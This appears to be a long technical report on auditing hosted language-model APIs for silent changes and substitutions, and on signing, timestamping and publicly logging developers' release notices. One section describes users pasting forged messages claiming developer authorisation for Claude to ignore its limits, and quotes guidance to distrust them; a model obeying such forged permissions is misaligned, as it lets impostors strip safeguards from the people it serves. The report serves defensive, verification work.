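In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers had no confirmed record of changes to compare with their alarms, so all 37 changes are only suspected.

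Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. This does not show that closed models are more stable, because most of the monitored endpoints belonged to companies that host other developers' open models. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the 10 providers. The researchers could monitor only endpoints that return token probabilities, and when they checked OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them.

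Monitoring of 19 OpenAI endpoints, for a combined 6.9 years, found no suspected changes. This is decent evidence that those endpoints, which included the dated snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, had no large, lasting shift in the first token. The result does not cover ChatGPT or OpenAI models that do not return probabilities. Checking only the first token can also miss changes, possibly including OpenAI's cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's working time. Chauvin and colleagues conclude that undisclosed changes are pervasive whether or not a model is open. Their data support this reasonably well for companies that host open models, but three suspected changes are weak evidence that it holds for closed models.

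Providers can also withdraw the access this method needs. The monitor had been requesting one token of output. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own service.

### Prompts on which two answers tie

In February 2026 several of the same researchers published B3IT, a detector that needs only the returned text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes its use of "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most probable first token. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt produces the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model, while a border input produces sometimes one token and sometimes another. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which only one of those tokens appears.

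The paper derives this from a signal-to-noise ratio. For a small change to the weights in a direction *h*, at temperature *τ*,

SNR² = *h*ᵀ*J*ᵀΣ*Jh* / *τ*².

Here *J* describes how the candidates' scores respond to the weights, and Σ describes how much the chosen token varies from one reply to the next. If one token clearly leads, Σ shrinks faster than *τ*² as the temperature approaches zero, and the signal disappears. If two tokens tie, Σ stays above zero while *τ*² shrinks toward zero, so the ratio grows without limit for almost any direction of change. Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and variation between batches make near-ties behave like exact ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

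To set up the detector, a tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, keeps those that produce different replies, and samples each of these 50 times as a reference. Each later check takes three replies to each of five prompts. Averaging over five prompts reduces the effect of chance results, which would make a single prompt unreliable: an unchanged model with two equally likely replies gives the same one all three times in a quarter of checks. In live use, the researchers also required the shift to last at least four days.

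Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days flagged eight changes. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. One alarm matched an entry in a public changelog. On January 29, the hosting company Together AI had redirected the name `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to `Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512`, a newer model with about twice as many weights. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, calls the new model "entirely different" and says the redirect was silent for users despite the public announcement. This match is the best evidence that the detector works on live services, but it is little help in estimating how many of the other seven alarms were real.

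### A substitute behind some of the answers

A provider could also send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which would barely change the average results. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write.

The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to score each returned answer. At every token the copy computes the surprisal *s*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it would have given that token. It also computes *H*, the surprisal it would expect on average at that point, and *σ*², the expected variance. The score for the whole answer is

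*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*².

A score near zero means the answer is about as surprising as the model's own writing. Honest providers can shift all their scores in the same direction by choosing an unusual temperature, penalizing repeated words or adding a default system prompt. The test therefore uses the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

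If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, a batch of 200 answers from an honest service would contain 0.27 such answers on average. Real services' scores don't fit the curve that neatly, so Mei and colleagues generated answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations for each type of test and set the limit high enough to keep false alarms to about 5% in every configuration. The limits ranged from 5 to 8 atypical answers out of 200.

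They tried the test on 26 endpoints that appeared honest from their documentation and a short check, 17 serving Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. Each audit used 200 requests, cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip. The highest false alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9%. To measure power, the researchers replaced an average of 10% of the answers in simulated audits with real answers from other models:

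| Advertised model | Substitute for 10% of answers | Power, short answers | Power, longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
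| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations. The other three, at 33%, 42% and 0%, all involve the previous release of the same model, to whose answers the newer release also assigns high probability. Doubling the batch to 400 requests raised the first two to 62% and 71%. It did not help in the third, where power stayed at or below 7% even when a quarter of the answers came from the old release. This gap matters because quietly falling back to an older version is one of the more plausible changes for a provider to make.

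API-TAIL is also designed not to flag some model changes. Its legitimate configurations include weights stored at lower precision, so a provider that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit weights should pass. The test checks whether the answers come from the advertised model in some acceptable form, so a service can change considerably and still pass.

API-TAIL requires a model's weights, so outsiders cannot run it on Claude or GPT. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, avoid this requirement by using the developer's own endpoint as the reference. They ask a model to pick from short lists of, for example, letters, numbers or colors, and compare how often it makes each choice with the reference. An audit uses five prompts and 250 requests, and cost no more than five cents for each of the four models they priced. It can expose a reseller that passes off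 one model as another, but it cannot check the developer in the same way because the developer's endpoint is the reference. To test for changes, an evaluator could store the developer's answers from February and compare them with new ones in March.

### Changes that affect few requests

A one-letter probe works when a change affects nearly every answer. But a safety filter or hidden safeguard may act on only a few requests and leave the rest unchanged. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 affected about 0.03% of traffic.

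If a change affects a fraction *f* of ordinary requests, the chance that *n* random requests all miss it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* is 0.03% and a tester sends 200 requests, that chance is 0.9997²⁰⁰, or about 94%, which leaves about a 6% chance that the tester sends any request the change affects. Raising that 6% to 95% takes about 10,000 requests.

A tester who receives a changed answer may not notice it, because a single weakened answer among 10,000 would look like an ordinary bad answer. In the API-TAIL experiments, a 10% substitution rate meant about 20 substituted answers in each batch of 200. At a rate of 0.03%, collecting 20 affected answers would take about 67,000 random requests, and a batch that large would also contain many more answers that were odd by chance. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble ordinary traffic, which may make detection look easier than it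 is. Anthropic expected very few organizations to send the affected requests, so an evaluator who never asked about building language models might send a million prompts without triggering the safeguard.

Probes aimed at the right subject are far more likely to trigger the safeguard. If half of a tester's questions about training frontier models triggered it, five questions would give a 97% chance of triggering it at least once. If only one in ten did, 29 questions would give a 95% chance. To choose such questions, the tester has to know or guess what the developer has restricted. In this case the system card named the subject, which helped an outside tester more than thousands of extra requests would have.

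Even with good probes, testers need a baseline for comparison. Fable 5 had the safeguard from release, so they had no earlier answers from an unrestricted version. Repeated sampling would have worked much better if Anthropic had added the safeguard later, in July for example.

### Making sense of an alarm

In December 2025, the Stability Monitor reported a change in a model hosted by the company Parasail. Leshin and colleagues learned the cause from Parasail, which told them that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware provider. They could not have distinguished this from new weights using the model's answers alone. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible reasons for a model substitution, and all three can leave the same traces in the text.

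An alarm also doesn't show whether the provider announced the change. Together AI's redirect was public, while Lambda and Nebius would not discuss theirs, yet the monitors detected the same kind of jump in both cases. A tester who calls every alarm an undisclosed change will sometimes accuse a provider that had published the details.

The results apply only to the answers the tester received. Other users may be getting a different configuration, and a dishonest provider could recognize the test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues point out that the substitution rate in an audit would then differ from the rate ordinary users experience. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing on resellers of commercial models, cautions against treating a pass as proof that the provider serves the model it claims to. Checking what runs for everyone requires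 evidence from inside the service, such as attestation, in which hardware signs a report of the software on a machine.

A published version history would make alarms easier to interpret. For each change, it should give the time, the affected names and regions, and the part that changed. Suppose a daily monitor of Lark 2 raises an alarm on March 11. If Larkspur's history shows that the company moved all regions to 8-bit numbers on March 10, the evaluator has a likely cause and knows which results to rerun. If the latest entry is from March 3, the evaluator can ask Larkspur what happened between the March 10 and March 11 readings.

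Together AI already publishes some of this. Its changelog entry of November 5, 2026, gives a new model's name and numerical precision. Under the company's written rules for redirecting model names, customers must switch names themselves if a new version behaves very differently, or if changes to its safety policy or system prompt noticeably affect the output. In those cases, both versions stay available for two weeks. Its list of active redirects describes the Mistral replacement as belonging to the "same lineage", which is hard to reconcile with Chauvin's description. Because the history identifies both models, anyone who can still run the old one can compare them and judge how much changed.

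Dated entries also help testers measure their own tools. Someone who had monitored OpenAI's `chat-latest` could check whether the monitor detected each recorded switch to a new version, and estimate its power on a live service instead of on small models in a laboratory. This works only if the provider records each change when it makes it. If Larkspur added the March 10 entry on March 12, after hearing about the alarm, the entry would appear to explain the alarm just as well.

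## What a digital signature on a statement proves

Readers can use a version history to explain an alarm only if they know who wrote each entry and when. Larkspur's digital signature on its March 10 entry would link the entry to the company, but confirming the date would require a signature from another party.

### Signing and checking one notice

Suppose Larkspur turns its note of March 3 into a file with fixed fields. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

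```
model name:        Lark 2
version:           2.3
weights hash:      4be1…90d7
system card hash:  c27a…15ef
date:              March 3, 2026
kind of change:    safety filter
previous notice:   71d0…a8c3
```

The last field is the hash of Larkspur's previous notice. Larkspur signs the file and publishes the signature next to the notice. The format has to be exact, because even an extra space changes the hash.

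This example uses very small numbers to show how RSA, a widely used signature method, works. Larkspur chooses two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, together with the number 3. It uses the primes to work out a secret number, 7. If the notice's hash is 2, the signature is the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 55, which is 18. A reader cubes the signature to get 5,832, divides by 55, and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the notice's hash. If somebody changes a field and the hash becomes 3, the reader still gets 2 from the signature and rejects the notice. Anyone can find the secret number here by splitting 55 into 5 and 11, but real keys use products of more than 600 digits, which nobody has a practical way to split. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the same comparison for signed models.

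Now suppose Larkspur issues another notice on April 7, which contains the hash of the March 3 notice. Readers can then make three checks:

| Alteration | Signature on the March 3 notice | System card against its hash | Link from the April 7 notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes "safety filter" to "system prompt" | **Fails** | Passes | **Fails** |
| An intruder edits the system card | Passes | **Fails** | Passes |
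| An intruder edits the card and puts its new hash in the notice | **Fails** | Passes | **Fails** |
| Larkspur changes "safety filter" to "system prompt" and signs again | Passes | Passes | **Fails** |

Larkspur could hide the last alteration by rewriting and signing the April notice as well. A reader who had kept the original March notice would then have two versions with the same date and valid Larkspur signatures. Larkspur would find it much harder to dismiss them as forgeries than to dismiss a screenshot.

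The padlock in a web browser offers less protection than a signature. It shows that a page came from Larkspur's website, but anyone who can edit the website can change the page without affecting the padlock, and a saved copy doesn't prove where it came from. If Larkspur had signed its note, the employee who deleted words from it on March 20 would have needed the signing key as well as access to the website.

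### How readers learn whose key it is

Readers need a way to tell Larkspur's public key from one that an impostor has created in its name.

The simplest method is to publish the key on the company's website. Anthropic does this for Claude Code. Since version 2.1.89, each release has come with a signed list of hashes of the program files for every supported system. Users download the public key from a fixed address and compare its 40-character fingerprint with the one in the installation guide. An intruder who controlled both pages could replace the key and the fingerprint together. Users who had saved the key earlier could notice the switch, but new users could not.

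A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a person or organization. Computers come with a list of accepted authorities, so users don't have to compare fingerprints. The Mac version of Claude Code, for example, carries a signature in the name of "Anthropic PBC" that Apple's software can check. Users then depend on the authority to identify its customers properly and protect its own key.

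Sigstore, an open-source signing service, links keys to login identities. Sigstore describes the usual procedure, which for a Larkspur notice would run as follows:

1. An employee logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub.
2. The signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key, with proof of the login, to Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. The authority issues a certificate that links the key to the login identity and expires after ten minutes.
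4. The program signs the notice and records the signature and certificate in Sigstore's public log. It can then discard the secret key.

Readers check the signer's identity, such as notices@larkspur.example, instead of looking for a particular key. The *Security model* of PyPI, Python's main package site, calls this a tradeoff between usability and trust. Signers no longer have to protect a key for years, but everyone relies on Sigstore's certificate authority to link keys to the right identities.

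According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature shows that the signer logged in under a particular identity at a particular time. But the signer may have hijacked the account or lacked the authority to sign the text, so readers need to know which identities may sign which statements. If Larkspur announces that only notices@larkspur.example signs its model notices, readers can reject a notice that an intern signed from a genuine company address.

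### Dates, lost keys and stolen keys

Larkspur can type any date into its notice. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside timestamp authority, which receives a hash, adds the current time and signs both. If Larkspur signed its entry dated March 10 on March 12, an honest authority would timestamp it March 12. The timestamp would show that the signature existed by then, but not when Larkspur switched Lark 2 to 8-bit numbers.

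Sigstore recommends timestamping the signature instead of the document. A timestamp on the document would show that the text existed on March 3, but somebody could have signed it months later with a stolen key. Sigstore also needs reliable times because its certificates expire after ten minutes. Readers nearly always check a signature after that, so they have to know that the signer used the certificate while it was valid. Sigstore originally relied on its own log's internal clock, which outsiders could not verify, and the recorded times could be changed without detection. It now also accepts signed timestamps from outside authorities.

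If Larkspur loses its secret key and nobody has stolen it, people can still verify the old signatures. But the company needs a new key for future notices, and an impostor could announce a "new Larkspur key" just as easily. Larkspur can prepare for this by using its current key to sign a statement that names a backup key. It can also divide control among several people. Sigstore's documentation describes an arrangement with five top-level keys, in which any change to those keys needs signatures from three of them.

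Theft is harder to deal with. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that malware had infected two employees' computers and stolen credentials from code repositories that contained signing certificates for its apps. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the company found no malicious software signed with those certificates, but replaced them anyway. It delayed revoking the old Mac certificate until June 12 because revocation could stop Macs from downloading genuine apps or opening them for the first time. Until then, it arranged for Apple's approval system to reject new apps that used the old certificate. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that earlier that year, an attack on Axios, a software library, may also have exposed an OpenAI certificate for signing Mac apps.

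A developer whose signing key was stolen would face a similar choice. If Larkspur revoked its key completely, all its old notices would fail the check, but if it didn't, the thief could keep signing new ones. Sigstore recommends a system that records when the theft happened, so that readers can still accept earlier signatures. The signatures also need trusted timestamps, because otherwise the thief could backdate a false notice.

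Certificates that expire after ten minutes give an attacker much less to steal, but an attacker who takes over an employee's login can obtain a new one. Sigstore does not handle stolen accounts itself, but it recommends that every signer use two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a physical security key.

### Signing a model and its documents

The weights hash in Larkspur's notice has to represent many files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a project called model-signing that can sign them all together. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the project's first stable version on April 4, 2025. The program hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest.

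*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, explains this design. A manifest needs only one signature. If each file were signed separately, users would have to collect and check every signature, and the files could get out of sync. With a manifest, computers can still hash many files at once, users who need only some of the files can check just those, and the program can divide very large files into portions. Larkspur could use a hash of the whole manifest as the weights hash in its notice.

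*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format for these signatures. A separate file, or bundle, holds the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check it, so the developer does not have to alter the model's files. Developers can sign with Sigstore, certificates from their own company, self-signed certificates or plain key pairs. This choice makes adoption easier, but a successful check can mean very different things depending on the method. A self-signed certificate has no outside authority behind it, so the user still has to find out where it came from.

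To check a model, a user's program verifies the signature, hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the results with the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI advises running this check after the download and, ideally, again just before loading the model, in case someone has changed the files in between.

The coalition's paper also proposes signing three kinds of claims about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and data that produced the model, and a property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. Most of what a system card contains would be property claims, and signing them would not make them true. The coalition expects users who discover a false claim to trust the signer less. A signature on a faulty model makes it easier to prove who released it, so the paper cannot be right to suggest that signing makes developers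 "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

C2PA, a coalition best known for signed records of where photos and videos came from, has similar advice for models. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a signed record that lists a model's "ingredients", which for a fine-tuned model are the original model and the additional training data. These records can trace one release back to another, much as the previous-notice field links Larkspur's statements. The guidance mentions linking model cards as ingredients only as a topic for future guidance. The Coalition for Secure AI also says a developer could add a model card to the signed manifest. Neither document sets out a format for release notes or incident notices.

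### Who signs what

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs each model just before publication and displays a "Signed" badge on the model's page. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends also signing models at the end of training, because an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication.

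IBM signs the weights of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, according to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. IBM tells users to check for the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and still describes model signing as experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more automatic system that Google prototyped on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. The prototype signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity, then checks the signature and displays the result. Model authors don't have to do anything extra, but an intruder who hijacked an author's account could also get a valid signature.

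These companies sign models, and OpenAI and Anthropic sign software that people install. We found no frontier developer that signs its system cards, release notes or incident notices, but we did not search systematically, so this is only weak evidence that none does. The technology is unlikely to be the obstacle. Anthropic already has a public signing key for Claude Code, and it could sign a system card much as it signs a list of hashes. One of its employees also co-chaired the Coalition for Secure AI's technical steering committee when the coalition published its paper on signing.

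### When users cannot download the weights

The signature shows that Larkspur published `4be1…90d7` as the hash, but Lark 2's customers cannot tell whether files with that hash produced their answers. Unlike people who download an open-weight model, they have no files to hash.

A signed hash is still somewhat useful for a closed model. Larkspur's March 3 notice lists only a change to the safety filter, so its weights hash should match the one in the previous notice. Any reader can compare the two values, and a difference would reveal a mistake or an unlisted change. A match is much weaker evidence, because Larkspur could copy the old value. An auditor with access to Larkspur's servers could later check whether a set of weights matched the March hash. That would stop Larkspur from presenting different weights as the ones it had described, but the auditor would also need evidence that the matching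 weights were the ones used to serve customers.

When the engineer switches Lark 2 to 8-bit numbers on March 10, the new weight files have a different hash. The March 3 notice still passes every signature check, because none of those checks involves the running model. The notice also lacks hashes for the system prompt and the filter settings. Larkspur could add these hashes as commitments without revealing the prompt or the settings.

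C2PA also describes signed records for a model's output, which can link to the record for the model itself. A provider could attach one to each answer, committing itself to a claim about which model wrote it. Users would then have better evidence if they later caught the provider lying, but without hardware attestation they would still be relying on the provider's word.

### Unchecked, stolen and misleading signatures

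Most people will never check a signature by hand because the process is confusing. When users check the signature for Claude Code, for example, the verification program warns that "This key is not certified with a trusted signature!" even if the check succeeds. Anthropic's guide says this is normal and that users should rely on the fingerprint comparison. Users who get used to ignoring this warning may later ignore a warning about a real problem.

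Software can do most of the checking instead. The standard Linux package managers automatically check the signatures when people install Claude Code. An evaluator's test program could do the same with model notices, and a newsroom could check a notice once before reporting it to thousands of readers. A missing signature would look suspicious only to someone who knows that the developer signs all its notices. Under a rule that every notice must be signed, whoever hijacked OpenAI's press account on X would also have needed OpenAI's signing key, and a reporter could have asked for the signed version of Anthropic's supposed "confirmation" in April 2026. The developer would have to follow the rule even when an employee explains a model change on social media.

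An attacker with access to the signing system may not need to steal the key. *DiVerify* (2024) describes how the North Korean group Diamond Sleet abused a code-signing system to sign malicious versions of a CyberLink application. Keeping a key in a separate hardware device, an option in OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1*, makes the key harder to copy, but an intruder may still be able to sign with the device. Requiring several people to approve each notice would help more.

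A public log records a signature but does not block it, so Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* is too optimistic when it argues that logging signatures helps stop a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. Sigstore's *Security model* says users are responsible for watching for certificates issued in their names. If Larkspur never looks, it may not find out about a false notice until someone asks about it.

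A developer can sign a false or incomplete statement. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that the signature identifies whom to blame, which gives the developer a reason to be careful. This argument is reasonable for downloadable models, because anyone can rerun a test and show that a signed score was wrong. It is weaker for a hosted model that may have changed since the test, and the signature does not help if nobody notices that the statement is false.

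Standard fields could make omissions harder to excuse. Suppose Larkspur had to mark the weights, system prompt, safety filters, routing and numerical precision as "changed" or "unchanged" in every notice. An employee who knew that the system prompt had changed would have to disclose the change or sign a false statement about it. With free text, Larkspur could leave the change out and later say that the notice had covered only the filter.

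### Messages to a model that claim to come from its developer

Models can also receive false statements in a developer's name. For example, a user might paste in a message saying that Anthropic has authorized Claude to ignore its usual limits. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, tells the model to assume that it is not talking with Anthropic and to be suspicious of unverified claims to the contrary. Its reasons are that Anthropic does not usually join conversations and that people may imitate Anthropic to manipulate Claude.

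Under the guidance, Claude can be less wary of messages that ask it to be more careful, because a forged request for caution usually does little harm, while a forged permission could do a great deal. For example, if text in a user's message claims to come from Anthropic or the business using Claude and asks Claude not to curse, Claude can comply, since it would do the same if the user asked.

Under Claude's constitution, Claude should comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause or stop an action. A forged request could interrupt important work, and if Claude mistook a genuine one for a forgery, it might carry on when it should stop. The constitution mentions verifying such messages but does not describe a signed channel or any other way to do it. It is unclear whether Anthropic or another developer has one.

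In a signed channel, ordinary software could check the signature before the message reached the model, and add a mark that users could not imitate. Each message would need to specify its conversation and expiry time, or someone could copy a genuine permission from one conversation and use it in another. The model would also need instructions on which messages had authority over it. Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions in documents and search results as information, so even a genuine signed release note that Claude found online would not count as an order from Anthropic.

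## How a public log exposes altered, withdrawn or selectively shown statements

Even if Larkspur signs its notices, it could sign two different ones with the same date, or remove an old one from its website without saying so. A thief with the signing key could do both in Larkspur's name. A reader who has one validly signed notice can't tell whether a conflicting one exists. Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' public keys, once posed the same problem. Engineers turned to public logs after one authority lost track of what its systems had signed.

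### The breach at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that web browsers trusted. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue certificates for other people's websites. Someone with a false certificate for google.com who can intercept a user's connection can pose as Google, and the browser will show its usual padlock.

DigiNotar found 128 rogue certificates in a routine check on July 19 and revoked them immediately, according to the *Interim Report* by the security company Fox-IT. It found another 129 the next day and revoked 75 more on July 27. DigiNotar then believed it had contained the intrusion, but it had missed a certificate that covered Google's subdomains. Fox-IT found that attackers had used that certificate for weeks against about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. The certificate became public on August 28.

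DigiNotar had revoked 332 rogue certificates in July, but later analysis found at least 531. Laurie writes in *Certificate Transparency* that the final count may never be known because DigiNotar had no record of some of the certificates. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, parts of the logs on some of DigiNotar's servers had been deleted. DigiNotar was bankrupt by September 20.

Google had no way to notice the false certificate early, because only DigiNotar could have kept a list of the certificates it signed. *Certificate Transparency*, a specification from the internet standards body IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), describes public, append-only logs of all issued certificates. The logs do not prevent false certificates, but they let website owners find them. For instance, Facebook's security team discovered two certificates for Facebook subdomains that broke the company's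 internal rules, and had both revoked within hours, before anyone had used them.

Browsers can make logging hard to avoid. ImperialViolet (2012), a blog that explained the design early on, describes how a log signs a promise to publish a certificate soon, which the designers chose to avoid delaying new certificates. Browsers can then reject any certificate that lacks promises from several independent logs. An attacker must either submit a false certificate to the logs, where the victim can see it, or use one that browsers reject.

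Larkspur could submit its notices to a log in the same way, and evaluators' software could reject any notice that wasn't there. To get a forged notice about new weights past that software, a thief would have to log it, and Larkspur could then find it and warn people. However, nobody can impose this check on everyone who reads release notes the way a few browser makers can impose a rule on the whole web.

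### Eight notices in a tree

Downloading an entire log to check it becomes impractical as the log grows. Most logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which lets a reader check that the log includes a given entry using a small number of hashes.

Suppose a log contains eight notices. The operator hashes each notice, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash, called the root, is left.

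```
                    root
              /              \
           1–4                5–8
          /    \             /    \
       1–2      3–4       5–6      7–8
       / \      / \       / \      / \
      1   2    3   4     5   6    7   8
```

A reader who has notice 6 and the root wants to know whether the notice is in the log. The operator sends three hashes: the one for notice 5, the one for the pair 7–8 and the one for the group 1–4. The reader then does the following:

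1. Hash notice 6, join the result to the hash of notice 5, and hash them together to get 5–6.
2. Join that to 7–8 and hash again to get 5–8.
3. Join 1–4 to that and hash once more.

If the result equals the root, notice 6 is in the log, in that position and with exactly that wording. Changing one word of the notice would change every hash from the notice up to the root. To make a false version pass, the operator would have to find other hashes that lead to the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The reader does not need to see the other seven notices.

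The tree also lets a reader check that the log has only grown. Suppose the reader last looked when there were four notices and kept the root, which is the hash for the group 1–4. The operator now sends the hash for 5–8. The reader joins the two, hashes them and compares the result with the new root. A match proves that the first four notices are still there, unaltered and in the same order. If Larkspur had persuaded the operator to drop notice 2, the new tree would not contain the old root, and the check would fail.

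Proofs for other sizes are slightly longer. Proving that a log grew from six notices to eight takes three hashes, because six notices do not fill a complete branch of the tree. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof that an entry is present. A log with a million entries therefore needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes.

### When a log has two histories

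All these checks start from the root, so readers need to know they have the right one. The operator regularly signs the log's state, which is the number of entries and the root. It can't later deny a state it has signed, but it can sign two conflicting states.

Suppose Larkspur and a dishonest log operator work together to show two versions of the log. As entry 6, business customers see the warning that the new filter blocks some chemistry questions, while everyone else sees a spelling correction. Both trees have eight entries and a validly signed root, and every proof is valid within its own tree. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call this equivocation in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*.

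A customer and an evaluator could expose the trick by comparing their signed states. An honest log has only one root for any given number of entries, so two signed states with eight entries and different roots prove that the operator cheated. But they have to get in touch first. In *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015) pointed out that Certificate Transparency still had no way for browsers to check that a log was behaving consistently. They proposed "gossip", in which users' programs pass on what they have seen.

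Witnesses do this comparison in advance. A witness is an independent party that stores the last log state it signed. When the operator sends a new state, the witness asks for the proof of growth and countersigns only if the proof shows that the new state extends the old one. Readers' software accepts a state only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of signatures readers require determines how many witnesses must be dishonest for an operator to get two conflicting histories accepted. If there are *n* witnesses and readers require *t* signatures on a history, two histories need 2*t* signatures in total, so at least 2*t* − *n* witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. If readers require three of five signatures, at least one witness must be dishonest, and if they require four of five, at least three must be. If they require only two of five, the operator could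 show one history to two honest witnesses and the other to two more, and get enough signatures for both without any witness breaking a rule.

Readers' software also has to count logs and witnesses correctly. Before version 1.2.0, Sigstore's Go library could count one log more than once, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834*. A program set to require several independent logs could therefore accept a signature that a single compromised log had confirmed. Counting one witness more than once would similarly defeat a requirement for several witnesses.

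A witness checks only that a log's old entries are unchanged, so it would countersign a log full of forged notices. Monitors look for forgeries by downloading each new entry and checking whether it should be there. Without witnesses checking the log, a monitor could be reading a false history.

Nobody appears to run such a system for AI developers' notices, so the candidates in this table are only guesses:

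| Part | What it does | Who could do it for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Adds entries and signs the log's state | Sigstore, an industry body or a government AI institute |
| Witness | Checks that the log only grows, and countersigns | Infrastructure companies, universities, rival developers |
| Monitor for forgeries | Looks for notices the developer did not write | The developer itself |
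| Monitor for changes | Looks for notices that affect test results or contradict earlier ones | Evaluators, regulators, journalists, large customers |

Rival developers would make good witnesses because they have a motive to catch a competitor. Witnesses need not be neutral, as long as they don't collude with the operator or each other. Commercial witnesses also exist. Cloudflare already countersigns the states of WhatsApp's log of encryption keys and offers to audit other organizations' systems (Meunier and Galicer, *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*). Monitors may be harder to find, because reading notices takes time and judgment. Volunteers such as Willison currently do much of this work.

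### Sigstore's log for models

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers of open-weight models record their signatures in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Someone who downloads version 2 of a model could then check that they got the same version 2 as everyone else, not a copy prepared for one target. Publishers would watch the log for signatures they did not make. They have reason to, because researchers had found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, any of which might have let a stranger upload a model under someone else's name.

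Meiklejohn and colleagues measured how long it takes to hash, sign and log a model on a server with 128 virtual processors. Hashing the largest model they tried, the 2.3-terabyte Llama-3.1-405B, took about 32 minutes, and signing the result and recording it in the log added 0.6 seconds. The whole process took 1.4 seconds for the smallest model, gemma-2b. Users can check the signature and log entry offline, which added about 6 milliseconds to the time they spent hashing the files.

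The Hugging Face hub lets publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but fewer than 2% of its models have such signatures. Meiklejohn and colleagues want the hub to sign and log each model automatically when the publisher uploads it, which seems much more likely to lead to wide use.

Sigstore released a redesigned log, Rekor v2, in October 2025 and planned to make it the default. In a later, undated post, Sigstore says the older version will remain the default "for the foreseeable future", because programs that use the log would have to change to support v2, and will soon have to change again to support signatures that can withstand quantum computers. Rekor v2 is running, and anyone can choose to use it. NVIDIA's AICR project uses it by default, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*.

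The delay matters when a log shows different histories to different readers. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that witnessing would soon be part of v2, as a stronger guarantee that nobody rewrites the log. Sigstore's *Releases* lists "Enable log witnessing" among the changes in a software update of November 10, 2025. This shows that the software can work with witnesses, but not that independent witnesses are countersigning the public log.

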